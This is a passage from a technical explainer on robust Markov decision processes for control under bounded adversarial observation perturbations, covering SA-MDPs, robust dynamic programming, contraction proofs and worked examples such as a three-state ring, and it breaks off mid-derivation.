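# Robust Markov decision processes for control under bounded adversarial observation perturbations

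## What is control under adversarially perturbed observations?

Control under adversarially perturbed observations is the problem of choosing good actions when an adversary may alter sensor readings in the most damaging way a stated limit allows. The adversary can directly change only the readings. If someone tampers with a thermometer, for example, the thermostat reacts to the false temperature, but whether the pipes freeze depends on the real one. The problem is studied mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, and this work draws on control theory and game theory. The standard model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), adds the adversary to the Markov decision process, a much older model of sequential choice.

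### The ordinary decision process

That older model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The agent then receives a numerical reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). Control engineers call the agent the controller and the world around it the plant. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, advise reading this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. A car's position alone would not meet this requirement, because its next position also depends on its speed.

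A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state. A stationary policy depends only on the current input and does not change over time.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

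The value function V(s; π) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s; π) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′; π) ]

In words, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and the value function is the only solution to all of them. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, a standard result that Sun and Zheng (2024) recall in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*.

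All of this assumes that the agent's policy receives the state s itself, rather than a sensor reading that could be wrong.

### Bounded errors and norm balls

When a controller observes the state through a sensor, we need to specify how wrong the sensor can be, usually by measuring the distance between its report and the truth. Suppose a sensor reports a car's position in metres east and north of a landmark. Its error has two components, which can be combined into a single distance in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm takes the larger of the two absolute errors. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

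A norm ball is the set of all points within a distance ε of its centre, where ε is called the budget. With ε = 0.5, the ℓ∞ ball around (3.0, 5.0) is a square with sides of one metre, and the ℓ2 ball is the disc that just fits inside it. The report (3.5, 5.5) is at a corner of the square, so it is within the ℓ∞ limit but outside the ℓ2 limit, because its straight-line distance from the true position is about 0.71.

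The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls of radius ε differ little when an observation contains two numbers. When it contains d numbers, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie at straight-line distance ε√d from the centre, while the ℓ2 ball extends only to ε. For camera images, d runs into the thousands, so a perturbation budget means little without its norm and units. This report later considers whether either ball resembles the errors of real sensors.

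Researchers in this field first used norm balls in attacks on game-playing neural networks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the images that policies received while playing four Atari games, using policies trained with three learning algorithms. Earlier work had shown that tiny, well-chosen changes to a picture can change the label an image classifier assigns, and Huang and colleagues applied the same technique to a policy's actions. They computed how each pixel affected the network's preference for its top-ranked action, then shifted every pixel by ε in the direction that reduced that preference.

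On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 (ε = 0.001 in the ℓ∞ norm) cut the score by half or more in many cases. This change is less than one step of an 8-bit image, so rounding restores the original picture. The attacks were weaker but still worked when the attacker had no access to the target network and computed the changes on another network trained for the same game.

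These experiments measured the harm from a single attack that takes little compute, which tries to spoil the current action and ignores how the game continues. They did not show how much more harm a better attacker could do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced a model that makes this question precise in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They also showed that a standard network for the game Pong, which won by the maximum of 21 points without an attack, lost by 21 when an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255.

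### One step with an adversary

An SA-MDP adds a perturbation set B(s) to the five components of an MDP (states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and the discount factor). For each true state s, B(s) contains the states that the adversary may show in its place. The adversary ν is a rule that maps each s to a state ν(s) in B(s).

1. The world is in the true state s, and the adversary sees it.
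2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s). Where B(s) contains s, as a norm ball does, it can also leave the report alone.
3. The agent receives ν(s) and nothing else, and draws an action a from π(·|ν(s)), the probabilities its policy assigns to that observation.
4. The agent earns R(s,a) and the world moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). Both depend on the true s.

The next step starts from the true state s′, and the adversary chooses a new observation from B(s′). Each observation therefore stays within the limit around the current true state, however long the run. The damage from actions does accumulate, because a bad action can lead to a state from which even perfect observations would not help.

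If the adversary could show any observation at any time, the problem could become trivial, so Zhang and colleagues limit it to observations in B(s). In their experiments B(s) is an ℓ∞ ball, and for simulated robots they apply it to normalised measurements so that one budget can cover quantities in different units. A world of discrete cells may have no natural norm, so B(s) can list the neighbouring cells instead.

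### What the adversary knows, and what training may use

This literature assumes a strong adversary. Sun and Zheng give it the full MDP and the agent's policy, and let it interfere at every step. It knows the probability of each action given each observation, but not which action the agent will draw, because it moves first. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, summed over the whole discounted future, so it may let the agent collect a reward now if that leads to a worse state. It cannot change the state, the rewards or the transition probabilities, so it can only cause losses through the actions the agent chooses.

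Sun and Zheng describe the arrangement as a game between a leader and a follower, in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary studies it and responds. This order deliberately favours the adversary, since someone who breaks into a communication channel may well have studied the controller first. The model is also useful when nobody is malicious, because Zhang and colleagues also read the adversary as the worst case of ordinary measurement error. If a fixed policy secures a certain return against the worst choice from B(s), it secures at least that return against any milder noise within the same limits.

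Papers differ over whether the adversary may randomise or use what it has seen before. The 2020 definition makes the adversary ν a fixed function of the current state, which suits attacks on a network whose parameters are frozen. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary choose at random. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) lets both the agent and the adversary use everything they have seen so far.

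During training, the agent usually has information that it loses at deployment. Sun and Zheng describe the common assumption that the agent trains in an intact MDP and knows ε or has an estimate of it. In November 2026, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng still relied on access to true states during training in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Their agents chose actions from attacked observations, but the learning update used the true state and the true next state. At deployment, the agents had only the observations. They call this a modelling choice. It is easy to defend for a controller that learns in a simulator, where the true state is available, but harder for a robot that has to learn through the same sensors it will later use.

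### A car with a GPS error

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings and hits a wall because its reported position differs from its real one. To use invented numbers, suppose the car, treated as a point, drives east beside a wall that ends at the 9.5-metre mark, and its goal is on the other side. The policy is to turn at 10 metres, which clears the wall by half a metre if the reported position is correct. But if the GPS can be wrong by up to one metre, it can report 10 metres when the car is at 9, and the policy then steers the car into the wall.

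Turning at a reading of 10.6 would avoid this, since the car is then at 9.6 metres or beyond, but it makes the drive longer when the GPS is accurate. The two plans therefore rank differently by clean value, the expected return when observations are correct, than by worst-case value, the expected return under the most damaging adversary that B(s) allows.

Zhang and colleagues separated two weaknesses in their 2021 paper. A neural network may give the wrong output when its input changes slightly, as image classifiers can, or the policy itself may be fragile even without such errors. To show the second weakness alone, they computed the exact best policy, as a table, for a small grid with a reward at the target and penalties at traps. Without interference, the agent reached the target. When an adversary could report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one, the same agent repeatedly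 ran into a trap. The policy used no neural network, so a better network could not have been the remedy.

### The three-state ring

A three-state example from the appendix of the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the theory and is small enough to solve by hand. The states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring, and the agent has two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, while action 2 moves it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 back to S1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise.

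| True state | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 (stay) | S1 | 0 |
| S1 | 2 (move) | S2 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 (stay) | S2 | 1 |
| S2 | 2 (move) | S3 | 0 |
| S3 | 1 (stay) | S3 | 1 |
| S3 | 2 (move) | S1 | 0 |

The discount factor is 0.99. The adversary may show any state as any other, so B(S1) = B(S2) = B(S3) = {S1, S2, S3}. The three states form a ring, so each is adjacent to both of the others and the observation is off by at most one place.

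The table above differs from the published one. In the paper's transition table, action 1 moves the agent from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S2, but its reward table gives a reward for action 1 only when the agent stays where it is. The agent could then never collect those rewards, and the best clean value from S1 would be about 33.7. The paper reports 100, and its discussion treats action 1 as staying put. The version here reproduces the reported values and agrees with Kaplowitz and colleagues, who reuse the ring and have action 1 keep the agent in S3 for a reward of 1.

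When observations in the ring are correct, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, earning 1 at every step from any start. The Bellman equation for S2 is V(S2) = 1 + 0.99 × V(S2), which gives V(S2) = 100, and S3 has the same equation. For S1, it is V(S1) = 1 + 0.99 × V(S2) = 1 + 99 = 100.

However, the policy depends on telling S1 apart from the other two states, and the adversary controls whether the agent can do so. Suppose the true state is S2 and the adversary shows S1. The agent moves, as it should in S1, but earns nothing and lands in S3. Finding how a run of such false observations affects the value of 100 requires a separate calculation.

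The agent must not see its rewards during deployment either, because they can reveal the true state. Sun and Zheng make rewards available only in training. In the ring, a reward of 1 after action 2 is possible only if the true state was S1, so an agent that remembered this reward could infer that it is now in S2, whatever the adversary showed it.

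## How does it differ from uncertain dynamics and ordinary partial observability?

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces worst-case planning to 1973, when operations researchers were already studying controllers that see the state perfectly but know only roughly how the system will respond. Their model, the robust MDP, now has a nearly complete theory for its most common cases. Part of that theory carries over to false observations, and most of the difficulty of the SA-MDP comes from the part that does not.

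### Robust dynamic programming

Transition probabilities usually come from data that contain errors. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to these errors. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state s and picks an action a. An imagined opponent, called nature in the literature, then picks the next-state distribution p from a set P(s,a) of plausible ones. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build such a set from past observations of the process, so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%. A policy's worst-case return over the set is then a lower bound on its true return, with at least that confidence.

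Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, gave the conditions under which the following robust Bellman equation solves the problem:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ P(s,a)} [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The agent takes the action with the best worst-case value. If every P(s,a) contains a single distribution, this reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal policy.

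The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses V and W at the value function differ by at most d in every state, then for any fixed action and distribution, the averages Σ p(s′)V(s′) and Σ p(s′)W(s′) also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γd. Taking the minimum over p and then the maximum over a cannot widen it, so the right-hand side maps V and W to functions at most γd apart. An operator that shrinks distances by a fixed factor is a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, a function V* that it leaves unchanged. Applying the operator repeatedly leads to V* from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, about 920 rounds cut an error of 100 to 0.01.

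### What rectangularity adds

That argument does not guarantee that V* is the worst-case value of any policy. For that, nature must be able to make its worst choice in every state at once, and links between its choices may prevent this. Rectangularity rules out such links. A set of transition laws is (s,a)-rectangular if nature can combine any allowed distribution for one state-action pair with any allowed distribution for every other pair. It is s-rectangular if nature can choose freely across states, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

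Iyengar uses an urn to show how a rectangular model can go wrong. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The same unknown number of blue balls affects the probabilities at both stages. A rectangular model lets nature choose no blue balls at the first stage, so that "not green" has probability 1/3, and 60 blue balls at the second, so that a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. Red then has probability 1/9, although a third of the balls are known to be red.

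Modellers often accept such extra pessimism because it makes the problem solvable. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) assumes that each location an aircraft surveys has one unknown type of threat, but its planner lets nature assign different threat types to different actions there.

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the optimal policy follows in three steps. (For simplicity, assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that nature can attain each minimum.)

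1. In each state, pick an action that attains the maximum in the robust Bellman equation at V*. Together these actions form one stationary policy, π*.
2. In each state, pick nature's worst response to that action. By rectangularity, these responses together form one allowed transition law. Hence V* is exactly the worst-case value of π*.
3. Let Vπ be the worst-case value of any other stationary policy π, and let T be the operator on the right-hand side of the equation. T maximises over all actions, including those of π, so Vπ ≤ TVπ. Applying T again and again gives a rising sequence that converges to V*, so Vπ ≤ V* in every state.

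Thus π* is best from every starting state. Iyengar also proved that policies with memory cannot do better, and that nature gains nothing against a stationary policy by changing its choice between visits to the same state. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, add that the value is the same whether the controller or nature commits first.

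Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to s-rectangular sets, where the agent may have to randomise. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, an agent at a junction chooses between two roads. Nature decides which road leads to a reward of 1 and which to nothing, and the agent returns to the junction after taking either. An agent that always takes the same road gets nothing, whereas one that tosses a coin gets the reward half the time. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, nature could make both roads bad, and tossing a coin would not help.

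A stationary policy is guaranteed to be optimal here only if the set is also convex, meaning that nature may mix its options. If nature had to choose permanently which of two roads is good, an agent with memory could try one and learn which to take. If nature can mix, it can make each road good half the time, and the agent can't learn to prefer either one by trying them.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle for every choice of rewards. These sets require only modest extra computation. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions,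 robust and ordinary value iteration both needed about 150 rounds, and the robust version took roughly twice as long.

### False observations as uncertain transitions

Now return to the SA-MDP and fix the agent's policy π. When the adversary shows ŝ in true state s, averaging over the agent's draw from π(·|ŝ) gives an expected reward and a next-state distribution:

R_π(s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) R(s,a)

p_π(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a)

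The adversary's choice of ŝ from B(s) therefore determines the reward and transition law, with one such pair for each allowed observation. The environment itself has not changed, but from outside the agent the effect is the same as if nature had picked the dynamics.

This list is rectangular across states because what the adversary shows in one state does not limit what it may show in another. Unlike in the urn, this independence is part of the threat itself, since B(s) gives the adversary a new choice at each step. A sensor with one constant, unknown bias would lack this independence, because its error in one state would determine its error in every other state. Because the list is rectangular, the worst-case value of a fixed policy solves a robust Bellman equation, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the equation's operator is a contraction.

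In a robust MDP, however, the set of transition laws is fixed before anyone chooses a policy, so changing the policy cannot remove any of the adversary's options. With perturbed observations, the set depends on the policy. For example, in state S2 of the ring, under the policy that is best without attacks, the adversary can make the agent move by showing S1 or let it stay by showing S2 or S3. If the agent switches to a policy that always stays, all three observations lead to a reward of 1 and no movement, so the adversary has no influence left.

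### Where the classical proof stops working

The dependence on π would do little harm if the agent could still choose its behaviour for each true state separately. To find the best policy by the classical route, we would write

(T_πV)(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} [ R_π(s,ŝ) + γ Σₛ′ p_π(s′|s,ŝ) V(s′) ]

and then, in each state, choose the π that makes this largest. For a robust MDP, Grand-Clément's proof relies on the fact that the corresponding expression for state s depends only on what the policy does in s. The best choices for different states then never conflict, and step 1 above can put them together into one policy.

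Under observation attacks, (T_πV)(s) depends on what π does for every observation in B(s). The same observation may also belong to B(s′) for another true state s′, and the agent must respond to it the same way in both states. In the ring, the agent does best in S1 by moving on all three observations, because the adversary can show any of them, but does best in S2 by staying on all three. A policy can do either but not both, so step 1 fails.

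We can also see what happens if we ignore the conflict and solve the equation V(s) = max_π (T_πV)(s) anyway. For any single state, a policy that ignores its observations and always takes the best action for that state is immune to the adversary, and no policy can do better there. The maximum over π is therefore just the maximum over actions:

max_π (T_πV)(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

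This is the ordinary Bellman equation, with no adversary. It still has a unique solution, which by step 3 is an upper bound on every stationary policy's worst-case value. But this solution is only the best clean value, 100 in each state of the ring, and the worst-case values may all be far below it.

Zhang and colleagues needed a separate counterexample to show that an optimal robust policy may not exist, because the failure of this proof alone does not establish that.

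The severity of the conflict depends on how much the perturbation sets overlap. If a lift stops only at floors three metres apart and its height sensor can be wrong by at most one metre, every reading identifies the floor, so the adversary can distort the reading without hiding the state. The car with the one-metre GPS error can be at any position, so a reading of 10 metres can come from anywhere between 9 and 11 metres, and the controller has to use one response for all of those positions. In general, two true states can share a reading when they are no more than 2ε apart, if the adversary may report the points between them.

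One possible repair to the proof treats the observation as the state and lets nature choose the true state behind it afresh at every step. The agent can then choose a response to each observation separately. This model gives valid lower bounds on returns, but they can be much too low because nature, unlike the real adversary, can choose true states that are no longer possible. For an agent in the ring that always moves, nature can choose S2 every time, so the agent never earns anything. In reality, an agent that moves out of S2 is in S3 next and then in S1, where it earns a reward. It collects 1 every third step, for a return of about 33 from any start. Keeping track of which true states are still possible requires memory.

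### Sensors with known errors

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also hides the true state, but it specifies the probability O(o|s) of observing o when the true state is s. These probabilities are fixed and the agent knows them when it plans, so it can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the true state after every action and observation, and base its next action on that belief. Zhang and colleagues argue that such probabilities cannot describe an adversary, because it chooses observations as a worst-case response instead of drawing them at random.

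In the ring example, Zhang and colleagues consider an adversary that shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when it is S2 or S3. The policy that is best without attacks then takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. Now suppose that the same false reports come from a faulty sensor, and that the agent knows what the sensor reports in each state. This is an easy POMDP: the agent moves when it sees S2 and stays when it sees S1. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100 from any start, even though the sensor is wrong in all three states.

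An adversary that knows this new policy can switch to reporting S1 in state S1, and the agent will stay there and earn no reward. An SA-MDP would reduce to a POMDP if ν were fixed in advance and known to the agent, but the adversary chooses ν after the agent has chosen π.

The two models also define the best policy differently. In a POMDP, the agent usually knows the probability of each initial state and maximises its average return. Suppose the ring's sensor is stuck on S1 and each starting state is equally likely. As long as the agent learns nothing from its sensor or rewards, every action leaves the three states equally likely. Staying earns 1 in two of them and moving earns 1 in only one, so the agent should always stay. Its expected return is 66.7, the average of 0 from S1 and 100 from each of the others. Zhang and colleagues' definition of an optimal robust policy does not allow this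 averaging, because the policy must be at least as good as every other from every starting state, including S1.

### Perturbed actions

An adversary may instead change the controller's actions before they reach the motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sees the true state and chooses an action a, which the adversary then changes to a + δ, where each component of δ is at most ε in size. This limit resembles that of an observation attack, but the mathematics is close to that of the robust MDP.

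In state s, the adversary picks a shift δ that determines the result of every action the agent might take. The possible results do not depend on the policy, and a shift in one state does not restrict the shift in another, so the uncertainty is s-rectangular. More importantly, the agent's behaviour in s affects only what happens in s. Nie and colleagues proved that the worst-case operator for a fixed policy is a contraction and that alternating policy evaluation with policy improvement converges to an optimal policy. The improvement step is possible because the agent can improve its choice in one state without changing its choice in any other.

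If someone tampers with a car's steering, the car drifts, but its next position reading is correct and it can steer back. With a tampered GPS, the next reading may be false too.

### Four versions of the ring

We can use the ring to show how all four problems differ by changing only what the agent sees and what its opponent controls. The rewards R(s,a) and the discount factor of 0.99 stay the same.

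| Problem | What the agent sees | What is uncertain | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain transitions | The true state | Nature picks any next state after each action | 100 from every start |
| Partial observability | S2 in state S1, and S1 otherwise | Nothing else; the agent knows this rule | 100 from every start |
| Perturbed actions | The true state | With probability 0.1 at each step, an adversary picks the action | 90 from every start |
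| Perturbed observations | Any state the adversary chooses to show | The adversary picks its reports after studying the policy | At most 66.7 on average over the three starts |

In the first version, nature fully controls where the agent goes but cannot reduce the return, because every state has an action that earns 1 and an agent that sees the state can always take it.

In the version with perturbed actions, the adversary replaces the agent's action with a fixed probability, a formulation by Tessler and colleagues that Nie and colleagues describe. The agent picks the rewarding action in each state and earns 0.9 per step on average, for a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. The return would be 0 if the adversary could replace every action, so the table does not rank the four kinds of interference by severity.

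The limit of 66.7 in the last row comes from the stuck sensor. The adversary can show S1 at every step, and then no policy can average more than that over the three starts. Always staying reaches this average but earns nothing when it starts in S1.

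## How is the worst-case value of a fixed policy computed?

When the agent's policy is fixed, only the adversary makes decisions, so its problem is an ordinary MDP. Standard planning methods can solve this MDP, and the solution gives the agent's worst-case value.

### The adversary's decision process

Zhang and colleagues proved this equivalence in their 2020 paper. For a fixed policy π, the adversary's MDP has these parts:

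- Its states are the true states s.
- Its actions in s are the observations in B(s).
- Its reward for showing ŝ is −R_π(s,ŝ), the negative of the agent's expected reward.
- Its next state comes from p_π(s′|s,ŝ), and its discount factor is the agent's γ.

As in the previous section, R_π and p_π are averages over the agent's actions. The agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the agent's random choice of action is one more source of randomness for the adversary.

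In the formal proof, the adversary may show the agent any state, but it receives a large penalty for an observation outside B(s). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any penalty above 100 is enough. The agent's return never exceeds 100, so the penalty for a single forbidden observation would exceed anything the adversary could gain from it.

Like any finite MDP, this one has a deterministic stationary optimal policy. That policy is a worst-case adversary from every starting state.

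In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the construction to adversaries that can change states, actions or rewards as well as observations. They split each time step into four moments, one for each kind of interference. The resulting MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so computing a worst attack takes polynomial time.

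They tried this on a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach the opposite corner. It earns 1 on entering the corner and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. Without interference, the best policy earns 3. The adversary could act only in two regions, at the top right and bottom left of the grid. Using false observations alone, it reduced the return to −100, the penalty for entering lava five times. It reduced the return to −160 by replacing the agent's actions, but only to 0 by moving the agent to other cells.

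### Why the worst-case value is unique

We can write the adversary's planning step from the agent's side, with a minimum over the agent's return:

(LV)(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a) + γV(s′) ]

This is the operator T_π of the previous section, written out in full. V is any guess at the value function.

To prove that L is a contraction, take any two guesses V and W, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Fix a state s, and let w be an observation in B(s) that attains the minimum for W.

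1. The minimum for V is at most the result of showing w, so (LV)(s) ≤ Σₐ π(a|w) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a) + γV(s′)].
2. By the choice of w, (LW)(s) = Σₐ π(a|w) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a) + γW(s′)].
3. Subtract the second line from the first. Both use the same observation, so the rewards cancel, and (LV)(s) − (LW)(s) ≤ γ Σₐ π(a|w) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − W(s′)].
4. The right-hand side is γ times a weighted average of differences, none larger than d. Hence (LV)(s) − (LW)(s) ≤ γd.
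5. The same steps with V and W exchanged give (LW)(s) − (LV)(s) ≤ γd. So LV and LW differ by at most γd in every state.

Like the operator for robust MDPs, L therefore has exactly one fixed point, V*. Two fixed points a distance d apart would give d ≤ γd, so d must be 0. If the first application of L changes a guess by at most c, later ones change it by at most γc, γ²c and so on. The sum of these changes is finite, so the guesses converge to V*. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) applies to the ordinary Bellman operators.

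We still need to show that V* is the worst-case value. Let V_ν be the agent's value against an adversary ν. Since L takes the minimum over all allowed observations, LV_ν ≤ V_ν in every state. L also preserves order, so applying it repeatedly gives a non-increasing sequence, which converges to V*. Therefore V* ≤ V_ν for every ν. If the adversary shows a minimising observation in each state, the agent's value is exactly V*, because V* solves the Bellman equation for that adversary.

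The adversary's value function is −V*. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar relation for an adversary that is penalized for departing from a given distribution of observations. A learning algorithm can then estimate one value function and use it for both the agent and the adversary.

### The evaluation algorithm

The proof also supplies a method of calculation:

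1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each true state s and each observation ŝ in B(s), compute Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a) + γV(s′)].
3. Replace V(s) with the smallest of these results, and record the observation that produced it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest change in a round, Δ, falls below a chosen threshold.

The recorded observations define a worst-case or nearly worst-case adversary. Each iteration goes through every combination of true state, allowed observation, action and next state, which is fast for a small grid but impossible for camera images.

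After k rounds, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. The initial error is unknown, but Δ also limits the remaining error, which is at most γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 99Δ, so a program that stops at Δ = 0.01 may still be wrong by almost 1. To guarantee an error below 0.01, it has to continue until Δ is about 0.0001.

The meaning of an unfinished calculation depends on the starting guess. If rewards are never negative and V starts at 0, the guesses can only rise, so stopping early gives a lower bound on the worst-case value. If V starts at the clean value, the guess after k rounds is the exact value against an adversary that interferes for k steps and then stops.

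A smaller discount factor makes the calculation much faster. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same operator for a radio receiver that chooses channels from imprecise measurements of jamming power. Its γ was 0.3, so ten rounds reduce the error by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Two policies on the ring

In the three-state ring, the policy that is best without attacks moves when it sees S1 and stays when it sees S2 or S3. The adversary may show any state, so it can produce either action in every true state. Starting from V = 0, the first round gives:

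- S1: showing S2 makes the agent stay, for 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. Showing S1 makes it move, for 1. The minimum is 0.
- S2: showing S1 makes the agent move, for 0. Showing S2 or S3 makes it stay, for 1. The minimum is 0.
- S3: the options are the same as in S2, and the minimum is 0.

The values have not changed, so 0 is already the fixed point. The worst attack therefore reduces the policy's value from 100 to 0 in every state.

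The second policy ignores its observations and picks each of the two actions with probability 0.5. Each state has one rewarding action, so the agent earns 0.5 per step on average whatever the adversary shows. Its clean value and its worst-case value are both 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

The table shows each round of the algorithm for both policies. Each round uses only the values from the previous round. In every round, all three states have the same value.

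| Round | Best policy without attacks, starting from 100 | Coin-flip policy, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.01 | 0.995 |
| 69 | 49.98 | 25.01 |
| 917 | 0.01 | 50.00 |

The middle column starts from the clean value, so its entries also show the effect of a temporary attack. An adversary that interferes for 69 steps and then stops removes half the policy's value.

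### Continuous states, no discounting and memory

Most sensor readings are continuous, so sums over next states become integrals and B(s) contains infinitely many observations. There may then be no worst observation. Suppose a vehicle's speed rises with its position reading up to 10 but drops to zero when the reading is exactly 10. An adversary that wants the highest speed can report 9.9, 9.99 and so on, and each report does more harm than the last.

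A minimum does exist if B(s) is compact and the expected outcome changes continuously with the observation. Closed norm balls in finitely many dimensions are compact, and many neural network policies have action probabilities that vary continuously. Without these conditions we can replace the minimum with the infimum, the greatest lower bound. The operator still contracts because two infima never differ by more than the largest difference between the quantities compared. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) uses this inequality to prove contraction for bounded functions on a continuous space. Some adversary then comes as close to the worst case as we like. (There is also a technical condition: the adversary's choices must form a measurable function, so that expectations make sense.)

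Even when a worst adversary exists, a program cannot visit infinitely many states or search every ball completely. Researchers therefore approximate the adversary, for instance by training a neural network to choose the observations. The policy's value under any attack found this way is only an upper bound on its worst-case value, because a more damaging attack may exist.

The proof fails when γ = 1 because L no longer shrinks distances. Every constant function then solves V = LV for the ring policy that is best without attacks, so the equation does not determine the value. The coin-flip policy also has no finite value in this case. Zhang and colleagues give the attacked agent's return as −∞ in their 2021 grid example, but this is possible only without discounting. They state γ = 0.9, and with that discount a penalty of 1 at every step would add up to −10.

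If each run has a fixed limit of H steps, starting from zero and applying L exactly H times gives the exact worst-case value, even when γ = 1. The worst observation may then depend on how many steps remain.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) leave adversaries with memory to future work. But when the policy is stationary and the adversary's MDP is finite and discounted, an adversary that remembers the whole run can do no extra harm, because no rule that uses the past does better in such an MDP than the best stationary rule.

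This changes if the agent has memory, because it may respond differently to the same observation at different times. As McMahan and colleagues point out, the adversary's state must then include whatever the agent remembers. If the agent stores its last n observations, the number of states can grow exponentially with n. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) considers policies that summarise the past in one of finitely many memory nodes. For these policies, perturbations that depend on the entire history are no more damaging than those that depend on it only through the current node.

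The limits on the adversary may also depend on the past. A sensor's error might drift by only a small amount per step, so each false report restricts the next. If we add the latest error to the adversary's state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. We can handle a cap on the total number of false reports the same way, by adding the number remaining to the state. *TCRL* (2026), which studies attacks whose perturbations are linked over time, also proves that its worst-case operator is a contraction.

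### Bounding the loss from changes in action probabilities

The algorithm needs a model of the environment and few enough states to list. Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound in which the only policy-dependent term is how much the policy's action probabilities change under perturbation. They used it to justify penalizing such changes during training.

The bound measures change by the total variation distance, D_TV(p,q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all true states s and all ŝ in B(s).

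A short derivation starts by treating the policy and its worst adversary as a single policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)). Let V be the clean value and W the worst-case value. Let Q_W(s,a) be the return from taking action a in s and facing the adversary from the next step on. Then:

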